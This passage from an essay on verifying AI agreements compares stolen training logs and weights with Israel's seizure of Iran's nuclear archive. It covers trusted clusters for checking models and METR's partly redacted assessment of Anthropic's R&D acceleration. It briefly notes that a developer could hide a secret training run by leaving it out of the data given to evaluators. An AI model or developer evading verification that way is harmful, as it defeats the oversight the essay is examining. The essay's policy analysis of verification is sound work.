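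Measures to protect privacy could also remove evidence. To verify a developer's work, inspectors may need access to training data or users' prompts, which can include medical records or classified material. Baker and colleagues consider, as one safeguard, keeping such data for only a short time, perhaps days. That would suit routine checks, but Israel seized the archive more than 14 years after the halt order. A treaty meant to settle old disputes could let developers delete the sensitive files while inspectors kept the hashes. The hashes could later authenticate a stolen copy, but they could not recover a file if no copy survived.

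Given these weaknesses, inspectors should treat stolen logs as a lead. Baker and colleagues set out steps for handling ambiguous evidence in general, starting with a request for clarification and then a focused investigation of particular sites or staff. More intrusive access could follow and, in extreme cases, a demand to switch off some of the chips. The IAEA similarly asked Iran about sites and then visited them. Switching off chips would not help with a training run that had already finished, unless the developer was still using the model dangerously.

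### Stolen weights and weapon designs

The archive contained warhead designs, and a theft of AI records might include a model's weights. Both are dangerous to circulate, but weights can be more immediately useful. A state with a warhead design still needs fissile material and a factory, while anyone with a model's weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. In the FlashProve tests that Pogorelec describes, the comparison system ran a model with 400 billion weights on eight H100s.

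A government that steals a rival's best AI model as proof of a violation also acquires the model. That gives it a motive Israel did not have, since Israel had no need of Iran's designs to build a weapon. Other states might reasonably suspect that the government's aim was to get the model. Scher thinks companies' security is unlikely to withstand attacks by well-resourced states, so such thefts are plausible.

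Sharing the evidence would be difficult too. The IAEA could let only cleared staff from nuclear-armed states see the warhead designs, but no treaty recognises a similar group of states as entitled to the most capable AI models. A rule modelled on the IAEA's might limit access to the few countries with leading developers, and each would then be judging its main competitors.

Technology may allow a better arrangement than choosing readers by nationality. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of chips in a building that both sides help to secure. Inspectors could test a model there, and the two sides would control what information came out. At the strictest setting, the cluster would output only whether the model complied with the rules. Inspectors could repeat a segment of training or compare two sets of weights without taking a copy.

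The protection would be incomplete for stolen weights, because the accuser would already have a copy, but it would let other governments check the accusation without each receiving the model. This might have helped with the claim about the archive's frozen warhead design, which very few people outside Israel have been able to examine. The accuser could publish the purchase records and power figures, since these reveal little about how to build a model.

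### When a developer opens its own records

A developer can also invite outsiders in. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, benchmark scores, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

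METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

Readers of the METR report, like readers of the Harvard report on the archive, have to trust a small team that saw more than they can. METR had better access, because it could question the people who did the work and look at internal data for weeks, whereas the Harvard team had a briefing from the officials who held the seized papers. METR also had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know roughly what is missing, while Israel has published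 nothing comparable for the archive.

Even with better access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

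However, Anthropic had not denied a training run, and it broadly agreed with METR's findings. A developer with something to hide would be less likely to invite evaluators, or might leave the secret run out of the data it gave them. Stolen records can reveal what a developer would never volunteer, but the thief chooses what to show. Stolen records and invited access would be more useful together, because evaluators could use a stolen log to decide which month and which chips to ask about, then check the log against the developer's own systems.

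In late November 2026, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.
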